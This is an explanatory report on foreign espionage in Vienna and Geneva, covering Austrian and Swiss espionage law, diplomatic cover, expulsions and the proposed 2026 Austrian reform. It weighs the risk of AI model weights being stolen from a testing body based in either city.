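# Counterintelligence weakness in Vienna and Geneva and the risk to AI models tested there

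## Why spies gather in Vienna and Geneva

Vienna and Geneva both host many international organisations, and Austria and Switzerland are neutral and belong to no military alliance. Foreign intelligence services have worked in the two cities for most of a century, sometimes against the host country, but often against each other and against the organisations. Governments looking for a place where an international body could test advanced AI models may well consider these cities, because every major power already has diplomats there. The models' safety would depend a good deal on what the host state can do about the spies.

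### What a host state owes, and how it protects

A host state is the country where an international organisation has its seat. It normally sets out its duties in a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the organisation. The host typically promises to treat the premises and archives as inviolable, so its police stay out unless the organisation invites them in. It also promises to guard the buildings against intruders, admit the delegates of every member state, and grant them the immunities they need for their work.

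Some of these promises make spying easier. The host must admit delegates from countries that spy, and its officers cannot watch the corridors and coffee bars where those delegates meet the staff. The host also does not usually promise to protect the organisation's secrets, so the organisation must do that itself.

Outside the building, the host state is responsible for counterintelligence, which means detecting, preventing and punishing spying by foreign states. Suppose an intelligence officer posted to Vienna as a diplomat befriends a technician at an international organisation and begins to pay for documents. The police can arrest the technician only if the criminal law covers spying on the organisation as well as on the host state. The host state cannot prosecute the officer, who has diplomatic immunity. Its foreign ministry can refuse to accredit such people or order them to leave, but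 it has little other control over diplomats. The country also needs a competent domestic intelligence service, one the other side has not penetrated, to notice the meetings. Often the first hint comes from a partner service abroad, which has learned a name from its own source and will share it only if it trusts the recipient to keep it secret.

Counterintelligence therefore has four parts, which depend on each other: law, control of diplomats, a trustworthy service, and warnings from partners. A service with a mole in it stops receiving warnings, so it misses the intelligence officers it would have been warned about and has nothing to put before a prosecutor or a foreign minister. Each part can also fail alone. If the law doesn't make what the technician did a crime, even an honest and capable service is of limited use.

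### Vienna: occupation and Cold War

Vienna had a reputation for espionage before the Second World War. Soviet intelligence identified Kim Philby, later a famous British double agent, as a potential recruit there in 1933, the historian Karina Urbach writes in Asia Times. But the postwar occupation made the city a centre for spying. From 1945 to 1955 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union administered Austria together and divided the capital among themselves. The historian Barbara Stelzl-Marx, who has researched Czechoslovak intelligence, attributes Vienna's role to Austria's position directly on the Iron Curtain and the presence of four governing powers at once, according to scilog, the Austrian Science Fund's magazine.

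The four-power arrangement was also loose. *The Spy Story Behind The Third Man* (Riegler, 2020) quotes Peter Deriabin, a KGB officer who later defected, contrasting Vienna with Berlin, where the lines between sectors were rigid. In Vienna, Soviet personnel and Westerners could meet, and local people easily became informers. Among these informers, Stelzl-Marx's team found displaced persons in camps and stateless people in dire need, and concluded that money may have mattered more than ideology. Some assignments were dull, such as finding out which trains ran from Austria through Hungary to the Soviet Union.

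The work was still dangerous. Riegler gives an estimate of 450 to 800 people abducted by Soviet services and their accomplices between 1946 and 1948, and notes that the Americans also seized people in the Soviet zone. A smuggler known as Benno Blum got a monopoly on running cigarettes through the Soviet zone in exchange for his gang delivering at least one wanted person a month.

The Austrian authorities could not stop any of this. A Communist Party member ran the state police until 1947. Two detectives, Anton Marek and Franz Kiridus, questioned refugees from the East and passed the results to Western agencies. Both disappeared into Soviet captivity and did not come home until 1955. Meanwhile, the British tapped Soviet telephone lines from tunnels, including one that Urbach says was under a jewellery shop. Siegfried Beer, founder of an Austrian research centre on intelligence, told cafébabel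 that the first important Soviet defectors went over to the Americans in Vienna. These defections mattered a great deal to Washington, which had not spied on its wartime ally and knew little about it.

Foreign intelligence services stayed in Vienna after Austria regained its sovereignty in 1955 and declared itself permanently neutral. In a 2018 BBC article, preserved as News Sniffer's *Vienna nest of spies*, Beer described the city as a base for operations into Yugoslavia, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and even Poland. He said the government wanted to stay neutral and found the arrangement comfortable: "Espionage was a business. It still is." The city also attracted spies because it hosted international organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up there in 1957 and the oil exporters' organisation OPEC in 1965, and a large United Nations complex opened in 1979.

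### Geneva: the League and the UN

Unlike Vienna, Geneva was never occupied, and the Swiss police never lost control of it. Foreign intelligence services came to Geneva because diplomats were there. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, made the city its seat in 1920, and delegations, journalists and lobbyists followed. In 1936 the Hungarian mapmaker Sándor Radó opened a news-map agency there, a natural business in a city full of foreign correspondents. Radó was working for Soviet military intelligence and ran a wartime network from Geneva until Swiss police broke it up in 1943. When the League dissolved in 1946, the UN took over its buildings, and specialised agencies grew up around them.

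Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) reported in *La sécurité de la Suisse 2026* that a significant share of Russian intelligence activity in Switzerland still targets other foreign entities on Swiss soil. In Geneva, according to the FIS, Russian officers under diplomatic cover attend UN assemblies and discussions, partly to identify people they might recruit.

An intelligence service might want different things from each organisation. The right-hand column below lists inferences from what each one does, not documented thefts.

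| Organisation | City | What a foreign service could want |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites | Vienna | What inspectors have found in a country, and where they mean to look next |
| OPEC | Vienna | Decisions on oil output before the markets hear of them |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), with both Russia and the US as members | Vienna | Other delegations' negotiating instructions |
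| UN Office on Drugs and Crime | Vienna | What governments know about traffickers and corrupt officials |
| UN human rights bodies | Geneva | The names of dissidents and witnesses who give evidence against their governments |
| World Trade Organization | Geneva | Positions in trade disputes |
| World Intellectual Property Organization | Geneva | Patent applications before publication |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Geneva | Other states' plans for technical standards |

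### What neutrality adds

A neutral state keeps relations with all sides, so all sides have embassies there, and their people can meet without having to explain a trip. It also tends to expel fewer diplomats, because expulsions usually bring retaliation and a government that offers its capital as a meeting place has more to lose from that than most. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most European countries expelled dozens of Russian diplomats, while Austria expelled only a handful, as Orla Barry reported in The World's *Inside the trial shaking Vienna’s long tolerance for spies* (2026). That restraint probably helps Russian intelligence. The FIS observed in its 2026 report that the Russian services are rebuilding or even enlarging their structures in Europe wherever nobody hinders them.

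Neutrality can only be part of the explanation. Belgium is a founding member of NATO and has much the same reputation, presumably because NATO and the European Union have their headquarters in Brussels. The concentration of targets seems to explain much of the spying on its own. The FIS names the multitude of targets as one of the main reasons for the very high threat in Switzerland: international organisations, embassies, multinational firms, universities, exiles and journalists, more densely concentrated than almost anywhere else in Europe. Central location, open Schengen borders and regular international events also help. The Swiss government's press release for the previous year's report, the Federal Intelligence Service's *Switzerland's Security 2025* (2025), also called the country a key target because it hosts many international organisations and is a centre of innovation.

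Moving a new institution to a country in an alliance would not put it out of spies' reach. Placing it in Geneva or Vienna would give the foreign intelligence officers already stationed there one more target among many.

### Three claims inside the word "hub"

Journalists and historians routinely call Vienna a spy hub. The term combines three claims that need different evidence: that many spies are present, that the state tolerates them, and that they steal secrets from the organisations based there.

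The evidence is strongest for the presence of spies. Vindobona's *Espionage Alert in Vienna* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Austria's defence ministry warned all members of the armed forces, including the militia, about 21 suspected Russian agents in Vienna. Swissinfo's *Swiss security situation is worsening, says intelligence chief* summarises the 2026 report by Switzerland's intelligence service, the FIS, which suspects Russia of keeping dozens of intelligence officers in the country, often under diplomatic cover.

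The famous totals are much less reliable. The tour guide in Barry's report told visitors that Vienna has 7,000 spies, a figure that originated with Beer's research centre. In an agency story carried by The Express Tribune (2010), Beer himself estimated 2,000 to 3,000, counting informants as well as agents. In 2018 Peter Gridling, then head of Austria's domestic intelligence agency, the BVT, spoke of a community of hundreds. These figures differ by a factor of ten or more, and much of the gap is probably due to different definitions of a spy. Counting diplomats would not settle the number either, because China, in the FIS's assessment, relies more than Russia does on officers who travel in under various guises and do not necessarily use diplomatic cover.

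Austria and Switzerland seem to differ in how far they tolerate spying. The evidence for Austria is fairly direct. As of March 2026, its law explicitly banned spying only when it was directed against Austria itself, and there had been few expulsions. Martin Staudinger, deputy editor-in-chief of the Vienna magazine *Falter*, told Barry that the country had decided to turn a blind eye. That is a journalist's judgement, but Beer's description of a cosy business is consistent with it. Switzerland's attitude is less clear. The FIS openly describes the threat and wants stronger powers against it, which suggests it isn't indifferent, but its officers still cannot arrest an accredited diplomat.

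The claim about theft matters most to a tenant, but it has the thinnest public evidence. Urbach writes that intelligence services regularly target OPEC, the IAEA and the UN drugs office. These attempts may not succeed, however, and an organisation that loses a document to a competent service may never find out. In the most prominent recent case, a Vienna court sentenced Egisto Ott, a former BVT officer, to four years in prison in May 2026. By Urbach's account, the material in that trial included data on dissidents, journalists and a Russian defector, and the contents of senior Austrian officials' phones. The case is damning about the host's own service, but it does not show that anyone stole from an international organisation. Beer's remark in 2010 that many of Vienna's spies worked on economic and technological secrets is more suggestive for a body holding valuable technology, but it is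 one expert's impression and now quite old.

### AI models as something to steal

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mostly of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers or more, which the developer's computers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards without repeating the training. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Most outside testers never have access to the weights; they send questions to a model on the developer's machines and study the answers. In a weight-access test, the testers can read, run or modify the weights themselves. Such a test can reveal more, but it can also expose the whole model to anyone who has compromised the testers or their building. Unlike a stolen IAEA report, which shows what the inspectors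 knew on a certain date, stolen weights give a rival the working product.

### AI bodies in the two cities

Geneva already hosts a good deal of AI diplomacy. The ITU holds its yearly AI for Good summit there, and government experts meet there to negotiate over autonomous weapons. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and set the dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Switzerland also plans to host the next in the series of international AI summits in Geneva in 2027. These are forums for talking and for assessing published research, neither of which requires a model's weights.

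Vienna comes into the discussion mainly because the IAEA is based there. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed that the most powerful AI efforts should eventually answer to something like the IAEA, an international authority able to inspect and test systems. A month later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke favourably of an agency on that model. Both were referring to the IAEA's function and neither named a city, so an AI inspectorate with similar powers could be based anywhere.

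Switzerland is trying to attract organisations central to the functioning and security of the internet. The NCSC's *Bericht zur Umsetzung der Nationalen Cyberstrategie 2025*, a progress report on the national cyber strategy, argues that a small neutral state with a long diplomatic tradition and strong legal certainty is well suited to give them a secure, lasting home. Switzerland could easily make the same offer to an AI testing body. So far there is no public record of a weight-access test in either city, or of a firm plan to base a body there that would run one.

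## What Austrian and Swiss law lets foreign spies do

As of early December 2026, neither Austria nor Switzerland has a specific offence of spying on international organisations. Austria's main espionage provision protects only Austria. After five years of failed attempts to widen it, the government published a draft in November 2026 that would also protect organisations based in the country. Swiss law already protects more kinds of victims, but prosecutors would have to argue that a body like the UN is one of them.

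### Section 256

Under Section 256 of the Austrian criminal code, anyone who, to the detriment of Austria, sets up or runs a secret intelligence service or supports one in any way faces six months to five years in prison. The online law database JUSLINE gives this version, in force since 1 December 2021, in its entry *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*.

The sentence does not define a secret intelligence service, but a foreign spy agency working under cover is the obvious case. Few agents will have set one up, so a charge will usually rest on supporting one, which is fairly easy to show. In a case that reached Austria's Supreme Court, Oberster Gerichtshof's *TE OGH 1999/3/17 13Os4/99* (1999), prosecutors accused a third secretary at the Czechoslovak embassy of running an informant in Vienna from 1986 to 1989. The informant, the sexton of the Karlskirche, reported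 on emigrants close to the Catholic church or to the dissident manifesto Charter 77, and on Austrians who helped them. The trial judges told the jury that even occasional work for an intelligence service counts as support. They also said the accused must have acted with at least conditional intent, which means seriously thinking it possible that each element of the offence applied and accepting that.

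The jury acquitted the diplomat, although a court had already convicted the sexton in separate proceedings. The prosecutors then challenged the jury instructions, and the Supreme Court rejected their complaint. Under one of those instructions, taken from a legal commentary, the existence of the intelligence service must be detrimental to Austria, but the individual message need not be.

The difficult element of the offence is detriment to Austria. *3267/A XXVII. GP*, a 2023 parliamentary motion by Stephanie Krisper, then an MP for the liberal party NEOS, summarises the leading decision, dated 6 June 1979. Under that decision, an intelligence service works to Austria's detriment if the act is objectively capable of impairing the state's vital interests. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any harm occurred, but the interests must be vital and must be Austria's. Krisper concluded that spying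 on the UN in Vienna goes unpunished as long as Austria suffers no detriment.

The limits of this gap are unclear. In an earlier motion, *Notwendige gesetzliche Anpassungen zur Stärkung der österreichischen Spionageabwehr*, the MPs Krisper, Einwallner and Stefan (2021) complained that different readings of "detriment" made consistent prosecution harder. They added that the domestic intelligence service's powers depended on there being a criminal offence to prevent, and that this link was missing when a foreign service wasn't specifically targeting Austria. The 2021 bill that created the DSN, Bundeskanzleramt's *Staatsschutz- und Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz*, lists protecting representatives of international organisations from espionage among the purposes of state security. If the MPs' reading still holds, the DSN doesn't always have the legal basis to provide that protection.

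### Section 319 and military intelligence

Austrian law does cover one kind of spying between foreign states. *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*, as published by JUSLINE, has been unchanged since 1975 and punishes anyone in Austria who sets up, runs or supports a military intelligence service for a foreign power or an international body. The offence does not require detriment to Austria, and the maximum sentence is two years.

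Section 319 is useful against someone who gathers military intelligence on one neighbouring country for another. But much of the information that foreign intelligence services want from the organisations in Vienna is not military, so collecting it would probably fall outside the section.

### An agent inside a UN body

Suppose a technician at a UN body in Vienna copies internal files and sells them to an intelligence officer from country A. The files are about country B and do not mention Austria.

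Country A's agency is a secret intelligence service, and under the instructions in the 1999 case a single delivery could count as support. The technician must at least have accepted that the buyer might work for such a service, which is harder to prove if the officer posed as a consultant. Section 256 also requires detriment to Austria, and on Krisper's reading it does not apply here because the sale hurts country B and the UN.

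If country A's agency also spies on Austrian ministries, a prosecutor could still argue that the technician supported a service that works against Austria, whatever was on the drive. The prosecutor could also argue that Austria's standing as a host is a vital interest, since organisations might leave a city where their files are for sale. Both arguments are inferences from the law's wording, and a defence lawyer would contest them.

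If the files describe country B's missile bases, prosecutors can use section 319, which carries a maximum sentence of two years. The offence of spying out state secrets, set out in JUSLINE's *§ 254 StGB Ausspähung von Staatsgeheimnissen*, covers only Austrian state secrets. It mentions Austria's relations with international bodies, but the UN's internal papers normally aren't Austrian state secrets. Ordinary offences such as hacking are hard to apply when the technician was allowed to open the files. If the officer is an accredited diplomat, immunity rules out prosecution for any of these offences.

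### Attempts to close the gap

The opposition parties NEOS, the Social Democrats (SPÖ) and the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ) introduced the 2021 motion. It followed the case of a retired army colonel accused of passing secrets to Russian military intelligence over at least 25 years in return for about €280,000. The MPs wanted section 256 to cover any impairment of Austria's "fundamental interests", which they thought could include spying on EU institutions. They also wanted longer sentences, partly as a deterrent and partly to let the domestic intelligence service investigate espionage earlier. The service could open an early inquiry into a threat only if it expected a crime carrying more than three years in prison, and espionage did not meet that threshold.

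Parliament adjourned the motion. Later that year it raised the penalty but did not change the definition, so the reform probably helped against people spying on Austria and did nothing to protect the UN.

In March 2023 Krisper proposed adding the words "a foreign state or an international organisation" to section 256. The justice committee adjourned that motion twice, as Krisper (2024) recounted in a third motion, *Gegenwehr Spionage*. By her account, the justice minister promised a reform only after the press covered the Egisto Ott case.

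The minister, Alma Zadić (2024), told parliament in May 2024 that the governing parties were discussing an amendment to punish spying by foreign services in Austria even when it targeted international organisations or other states. In August, Zadić (2024) repeated this aim and said officials were still working out the measures. According to Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?* (2026), an earlier attempt failed because the conservative ÖVP would agree to it only together with surveillance of messaging apps, which parliament approved separately in summer 2025.

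Few cases reached the courts in these years. Zadić's May answer listed no convictions since mid-May 2023 and one trial, of three Turkish citizens in Innsbruck. On 1 July 2024 prosecutors had four investigations open under section 256. A later answer published by the Austrian parliament listed 11 criminal complaints under the section since 2022, with suspects from Turkey, Russia, Tajikistan, Iran, Bulgaria and Austria. These numbers are small given Vienna's reputation for espionage, which could be due to a narrow law, a weak domestic service or skilled foreign spies.

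The current justice ministry's draft is dated 9 March 2026, and the magazine *Falter* reported its contents in April. The draft then remained with the coalition of ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS for months. In August, News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026) cited government sources saying the bill was tied to a new law on military intelligence powers. The defence ministry, which wanted that law, would say only that the two were connected. On 1 September, Jörg Leichtfried, the state secretary responsible for state security, said parliament could pass the espionage bill by the end of the year, according to Innenministerium's *Staatssekretär Leichtfried sieht strengeres Spionagegesetz als Antwort auf hybride Bedrohungen* (2026).

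### The draft of November 2026

The coalition announced its agreement on 11 November 2026 and published the text within two days. News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Spying to Austria's detriment would carry up to ten years, twice the present maximum.
- Spying to the detriment of an EU institution or an international organisation seated in Austria would become an offence, with up to five years.
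- Recruiting agents would be an offence, and so would being recruited.
- Cybercrime connected with foreign services would carry higher penalties.

The recruitment offences are aimed at what Leichtfried called "disposable agents", people hired for a single job such as photographing a facility. They often don't know whom they are working for, which makes it hard to prove that they meant to support an intelligence service. The SPÖ's *Spione müssen mit der vollen Härte des Rechtsstaats rechnen* (2026) says the draft also covers sabotage for foreign powers, including crippling computer systems and manipulating data.

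The draft puts the new protection for organisations in a separate section, 319a. It keeps Section 256 but gives "detriment" a much wider meaning. According to the wording quoted by the Freedom Party, an act would qualify if it could endanger Austria's reputation, security, prosperity or "other concrete and significant interests". This would replace the 1979 test of vital interests. According to *Falter*, as reported by Vindobona, a risk of political tension with a partner state would be enough, so spying from Vienna on another EU country could count as spying against Austria. The draft seems to fall short of Zadić's aim of protecting other states in general, so an operation against the embassy of a country with few ties to Austria might still go unpunished.

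Section 319a would remove the argument about detriment to Austria in the case of the technician at the UN body. It would probably also allow the DSN to open an inquiry early, because its five-year maximum sentence is above the three-year threshold that the MPs described in 2021.

None of this is law yet, and the present section 256 still applies. The draft is out for consultation, which in Austria usually takes about six weeks, and the government must then send parliament a bill. A vote before the end of 2026 looks unlikely.

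### The October arrests

On 5 October 2026, police in Vienna arrested two Ukrainians, allegedly members of their country's military intelligence service, on suspicion of watching a building in the city. News.at's *Mutmaßliche Spione in Wien gegen 3.000 Euro enthaftet* (2026) reports that prosecutors are investigating them under section 256. The prosecutors must therefore think that the surveillance worked to Austria's detriment, but neither their reasoning nor the identity of the building is public. Both men are presumed innocent.

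A judge first ordered the men detained because they might reoffend, tamper with evidence or flee. At a hearing on 5 November, only the risk of flight remained. Austrian courts must consider bail when flight risk is the only ground for detention and the offence carries no more than five years in prison. The court set bail at €3,000 each, and the two left prison on 9 November. They had to promise to stay in Austria, give an address there and not obstruct the investigation, and the court ordered them to keep away from the building. The prosecutors appealed, but this didn't delay the release.

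If the maximum sentence for spying against Austria were ten years, that bail rule would no longer apply to such cases. It would still apply to someone who had spied only on an international organisation, because the draft sets the maximum for that offence at exactly five years. An intelligence service that wants its agent home could easily pay €3,000.

### Would the draft protect a developer's weights?

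Section 319a, as publicly described, protects international organisations regardless of who owns the stolen material. If an employee of an international testing body in Vienna copied a private company's model weights for a foreign service, a court would have to decide whether the theft was to the body's detriment. It very likely would be, because developers would stop lending models to testers who had lost one. This is an inference, and no court has yet interpreted the new wording.

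The redefined section 256 might also apply. Foreign minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger presented the draft partly as a defence of Austria's reputation as a seat of the UN and other organisations. If reputation becomes a protected interest, a prosecutor could argue that a widely reported theft from a Vienna institution damaged Austria itself, and seek up to ten years in prison.

Whether a body is protected depends on how it is set up. An organisation founded by treaty with its seat in Vienna should qualify, but a private foundation probably would not. It is unclear whether the protection covers a visiting test team, the branch office of an organisation based elsewhere, or weights stolen from a contractor's data centre. The espionage sections would not apply to someone who stole weights for a rival company with no secret service involved.

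The law on business secrets could fill part of that gap. Krisper and her co-signatories noted in 2021 that economic and industrial espionage were already offences, and section 124 of the criminal code punishes spying out a business secret for use abroad. Model weights are plainly a business secret. It is less certain whether a provision meant to protect the Austrian economy would cover an American or Chinese company's secret.

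### The argument about journalists

The Freedom Party (FPÖ) says it wants real spies punished but objects to the draft's wording. Its justice spokesman, Harald Stefan, explains the objection in the party's *Nicht echte Spione, sondern Oppositionelle, Aufdecker, Regierungs-und EU-Kritiker* (2026). Section 319a refers to a "secret intelligence service or another secret service" and doesn't require that it work for a foreign power. Stefan concludes that prosecutors could treat a journalist investigating corruption in the EU, or a private research network, as a secret service acting to the EU's detriment. He believes ordinary people who research what goes on in ministries and pass on their findings could also come under suspicion.

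Stefan's colleague Michael Schilchegger quoted the official explanatory notes in the FPÖ's *Das geplante Spionagegesetz ist ein Anschlag auf die Rede-, Äußerungs- und Pressefreiheit* (2026). According to the notes, spreading false reports in an organised, manipulative way could be punishable under section 256. Schilchegger fears that a government would use this against its critics, and argues that words like "reputation" and "prosperity" are too vague for criminal law.

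The government's public defence has focused on the threat of espionage. Meinl-Reisinger called espionage a danger to Austria's security and reputation, and the SPÖ's security spokesman, Maximilian Köllner, said the country could not let anyone spy on or sabotage its authorities, companies and international institutions. Both spoke before the Freedom Party made its detailed criticisms, and neither addressed the missing reference to a foreign power.

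The objection has some force, though less than the party claims. The present section 256 doesn't mention a foreign power either, and a newsroom is not a secret service in any ordinary sense. Stefan himself signed the 2021 motion, whose phrase "fundamental interests" was hardly more precise than the wording he now attacks. But the draft adds an undefined "other secret service" and a very broad notion of harm, and together these could frighten people who have done nothing wrong. At an AI testing body, they could deter an employee from telling the press about a dangerous result that management had hidden. Adding "for a foreign power" would meet much of the criticism, and the offence would still cover the technician who sells files to country A.

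### Swiss law

Switzerland's criminal code has separate articles for political, economic and military espionage, and a fourth for military spying by one foreign state on another.

| Provision | Conduct | Who must suffer | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, section 256, in force | Running or supporting a secret intelligence service | Austria | 5 years |
| Austria, section 319, in force | Running or supporting a military intelligence service for a foreign power or international body | Nobody in particular | 2 years |
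| Austria, section 256, draft | Running or supporting a secret intelligence service | Austria, with a wider definition of harm | 10 years |
| Austria, section 319a, draft | Running or supporting a secret service | An EU or international body seated in Austria | 5 years |
| Switzerland, article 272 | Political intelligence for a foreign state, party or organisation | Switzerland or its nationals, residents or organisations | 3 years, more in serious cases |
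| Switzerland, article 273 | Obtaining a business secret for a foreign recipient, or passing one on | Nobody in particular, but the secret needs a link to Switzerland | 3 years, more in serious cases |
| Switzerland, article 274 | Military intelligence for a foreign state | Switzerland | 3 years, more in serious cases |
| Switzerland, article 301 | Military intelligence on Swiss soil for a foreign state | Another foreign state | 3 years |

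The basic maximum sentence is lower in Switzerland than in Austria, but a serious case under articles 272 to 274 carries at least one year in prison. The articles set no maximum for serious cases, so a court could in principle impose up to the general limit of 20 years. Each article also punishes some kind of preparatory work. For example, recruiting for political or military espionage is already an offence in Switzerland, while Austria is only now proposing to make it one.

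If the technician worked at a UN body in Geneva, prosecutors would have broader grounds under article 272 than they have under section 256. Article 272 covers political intelligence that harms people living in Switzerland, so files naming exiled dissidents in Geneva would clearly qualify. For files on country B's position in trade talks, a court would have to decide whether the UN, which operates in Switzerland, counts as one of Switzerland's organisations under the article. Article 301 would apply only if the files were military.

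Article 273 is the provision that best fits the theft of model weights. It covers anyone who tries to obtain a manufacturing or business secret in order to make it available to a foreign government, organisation or company, so a thief working for a foreign rival could also be liable. However, the secret must have a link to Switzerland. Weights belonging to a Zurich company would have one, but weights that a Californian company had lent to a Geneva testing body for a month might not, and a developer would be wise to get Swiss legal advice on that point before sending them.

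Even in a clear case, Swiss prosecutors need the federal government's authorisation to pursue political offences, including espionage. The government may withhold it to protect the country's interests, and will sometimes have a reason to do so because it values its relations with every delegation in Geneva.

The planned revision of Switzerland's Intelligence Service Act would change the FIS's powers but not these offences. The present act, in force since 2017, already lets the FIS tap phones, bug rooms and break into computers in espionage cases if a court and ministers approve. The draft the government sent out for consultation in 2022 would extend such measures to violent extremism and let the FIS obtain financial data in serious cases, including espionage. Bank records could help it find a technician paid by a foreign service, but prosecutors would still have to bring the case under the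 existing articles.

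## Diplomatic cover and signals interception

Many foreign intelligence officers in Vienna and Geneva work under diplomatic cover, posing as diplomats to gain immunity. The host country can therefore prosecute a technician who sells an organisation's files, but seldom the officer who buys them. The embassy building has similar protection, including anything on its roof. In practice, the host's only sanction is to expel people.

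### From accreditation to expulsion

Suppose country A wants a source inside a UN body in Vienna. Its foreign ministry gives an intelligence officer a diplomatic title, such as second secretary, and a post at the embassy or at A's mission to the UN. There are plenty of posts to choose from, because larger countries often have separate ambassadors to Austria, the OSCE and the UN organisations, each with their own staff (Murphy, 2026, *Austria expels three Russian diplomats over signals spying*, Reuters).

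A host state has less freedom to restrict a mission to an international organisation than an embassy, because it has promised to admit every member state's delegates. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which governs embassies, it can declare a diplomat unacceptable without giving reasons, even before the diplomat arrives, and can limit an embassy's size.

Once the officer takes up the post, the police may not arrest them and the courts may not try them. An embassy's administrative and technical staff normally have the same immunity from prosecution, so the officer could pose as a clerk or a radio operator instead. Only country A can waive the immunity.

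The officer then does a diplomat's ordinary work, which is also a good way to meet people. According to the latest annual report of the Swiss FIS (NDB in German), *Lagebericht des Nachrichtendienstes des Bundes* (2026), diplomatic cover gives easy access to people in politics, business and science, and receptions on the mission's premises let officers make contacts and recruit in a protected setting. The officer might meet the technician at one of these receptions and suggest lunch. Over some months, the officer learns about the technician's debts or grievances, asks for something harmless, such as a staff list, and overpays for it. By the time the officer asks for files, the technician already has something to hide.

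Russian services also recruit over the internet from Russia, but the FIS does not expect this to replace officers stationed abroad. A source trusts someone they have met more than an online contact who usually won't show their face.

If the host's counterintelligence service notices the lunches, the foreign ministry can ask country A to waive the officer's immunity. Country A will almost certainly refuse, and the ministry can then declare the officer *persona non grata*. The officer goes home, usually within days, and country A can apply to send a replacement.

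Some officers work without diplomatic cover. *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Austrian service DSN, describes Russian operatives who pose as journalists, and cases in which journalists of Russian origin lost their Austrian accreditation after coming under suspicion. It also describes "illegals", officers who live under invented identities with no visible link to Russia. Officers without diplomatic cover can go to prison if the police catch them, but they don't appear on the host country's diplomatic list.

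### Counting the officers

The most precise Swiss figures are a few years old. According to Swissinfo's *Russia poses the biggest espionage threat in Switzerland*, published after the German wiretapping affair of March 2024, the foreign ministry counted 218 accredited Russian diplomats in Switzerland, and the Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) estimated that at least a third of them worked for Russian intelligence. That makes at least 73 people. The estimate comes from the FIS's 2023 situation report. The press release for that report, *Switzerland's Security 2023* (2023), placed Switzerland among the European states with the most Russian intelligence officers under diplomatic cover.

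The later assessments are vaguer. NDB's *Sicherheit Schweiz 2025* (2025) reports that Russia and China both keep a strong staff presence and disguised posts at their diplomatic missions, and it expects international Geneva to remain a focal point. The June 2026 report gives only a figure of "dozens" of suspected officers for each of a few states. Most of the Russians belong to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. "Dozens" could mean more than 73, fewer, or the same number, so these reports do not show whether the Russian presence is growing.

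The FIS judges that China relies less on diplomatic cover than Russia does and probably has smaller stations at its missions. Expelling diplomats is therefore a weaker tool against China. The host country could prosecute a Chinese intelligence officer who came as a businessman, but it would first have to identify him, perhaps during a visit of a few days.

Austria's DSN ranks the Russian presence without counting it. Together, the embassy in Vienna, the consulate general in Salzburg and the missions to international organisations form one of the largest Russian stations under diplomatic cover anywhere in the world, according to the DSN. All three main Russian services post people there:

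- The SVR spies on political decision-makers, tries to influence them, and runs the interception stations in Vienna.
- Military intelligence, which the DSN calls the GU and most people still call the GRU, collects military, security and technological information.
- The FSB, the domestic security service, watches Russian opposition figures abroad.

The DSN's chapter on these services gives no head count. The closest to an official figure is the 21 suspected Russian agents in the defence ministry's August 2026 warning, and the authorities may suspect others.

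The DSN explains why the station is so large. Expulsions after 2022 shrank the Russian stations in most European countries, but the number of Russian diplomats in Austria stayed high, mainly because of the missions to international organisations. Russian services therefore use Austria to plan operations all over Europe and as a place to retreat to. The international organisations are targets themselves, and their presence also allows many of the officers to be in Austria.

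### Why a host hesitates

Russia usually retaliates in kind, and Austria presumably has far fewer people in Moscow than Russia has in Vienna, so equal numbers of expulsions hurt Austria more. Retaliation can also harm trade. Vindobona's *Russia Expels Austrian Business Delegates* (2026) reported in late October that Moscow had expelled Austrian trade representatives, though it is unclear which Austrian action prompted this.

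A host country's duties to the international organisations on its soil also make expulsions harder. Austria can cut the Russian embassy's staff as a bilateral matter, but removing a large part of Russia's mission to the UN would interfere in the work of an organisation to which Russia belongs. Other members might then wonder whether their own delegates could be expelled.

There can also be a professional reason to wait, because an officer whom the DSN has identified may lead it to sources, and it would have to identify the replacement from scratch. Meduza's *Austria orders expulsion of four Russian diplomats suspected of spying* (2026) summarises a report in the Austrian magazine *Profil* that four Russians whom Austria expelled in October 2026 had been on internal lists of suspects for some time. An inquiry began only in mid-August, after the Russian investigative outlet Proekt had written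 about links between Russian diplomats in Europe and the intelligence services. The delay could have been patience, but reluctance seems more likely if it took a press report to start the inquiry.

Expulsions may also change how foreign services spy. The DSN says that as their stations shrank, Russian services turned more to proxies, outsiders who carry out jobs for an intelligence service and often have a criminal background. Using proxies makes it harder to prove who gave the order. However, proxies have no immunity and are probably less able than diplomats to befriend senior officials, so the change also has some benefit for the host country. The DSN favours acting consistently against spying from Austrian soil, because tolerating it would leave a lasting security risk and damage the country's reputation.

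### The antennas in Vienna

The Russian embassy in Vienna has satellite dishes on its roof, as does a residential compound for Russian diplomats in Donaustadt, the district that also contains the UN complex. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, the compound dates from 1983 and is nicknamed "Russencity". The dishes alone are weak evidence of interception, since embassies commonly use them to communicate with their capitals.

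Most of the public evidence that the dishes do more than communicate with Moscow comes from outside observers. The Insider reports that NomenNescio, a Viennese group of engineers and enthusiasts, photographed the roofs for two years and found that most of the dishes pointed at four satellites that provide links between Africa and Europe. The group also found that the receivers had attachments that let them search a much broader range of signals than standard equipment. An embassy would have no obvious need for either just to communicate with Moscow. In March 2026, The Moscow Times (2026) summarised a Financial Times investigation in which observers had seen a large dish change direction around the time of the Munich Security Conference in February and then return to its old position. This is suggestive, but the timing could be a coincidence and nobody has shown what the dish received.

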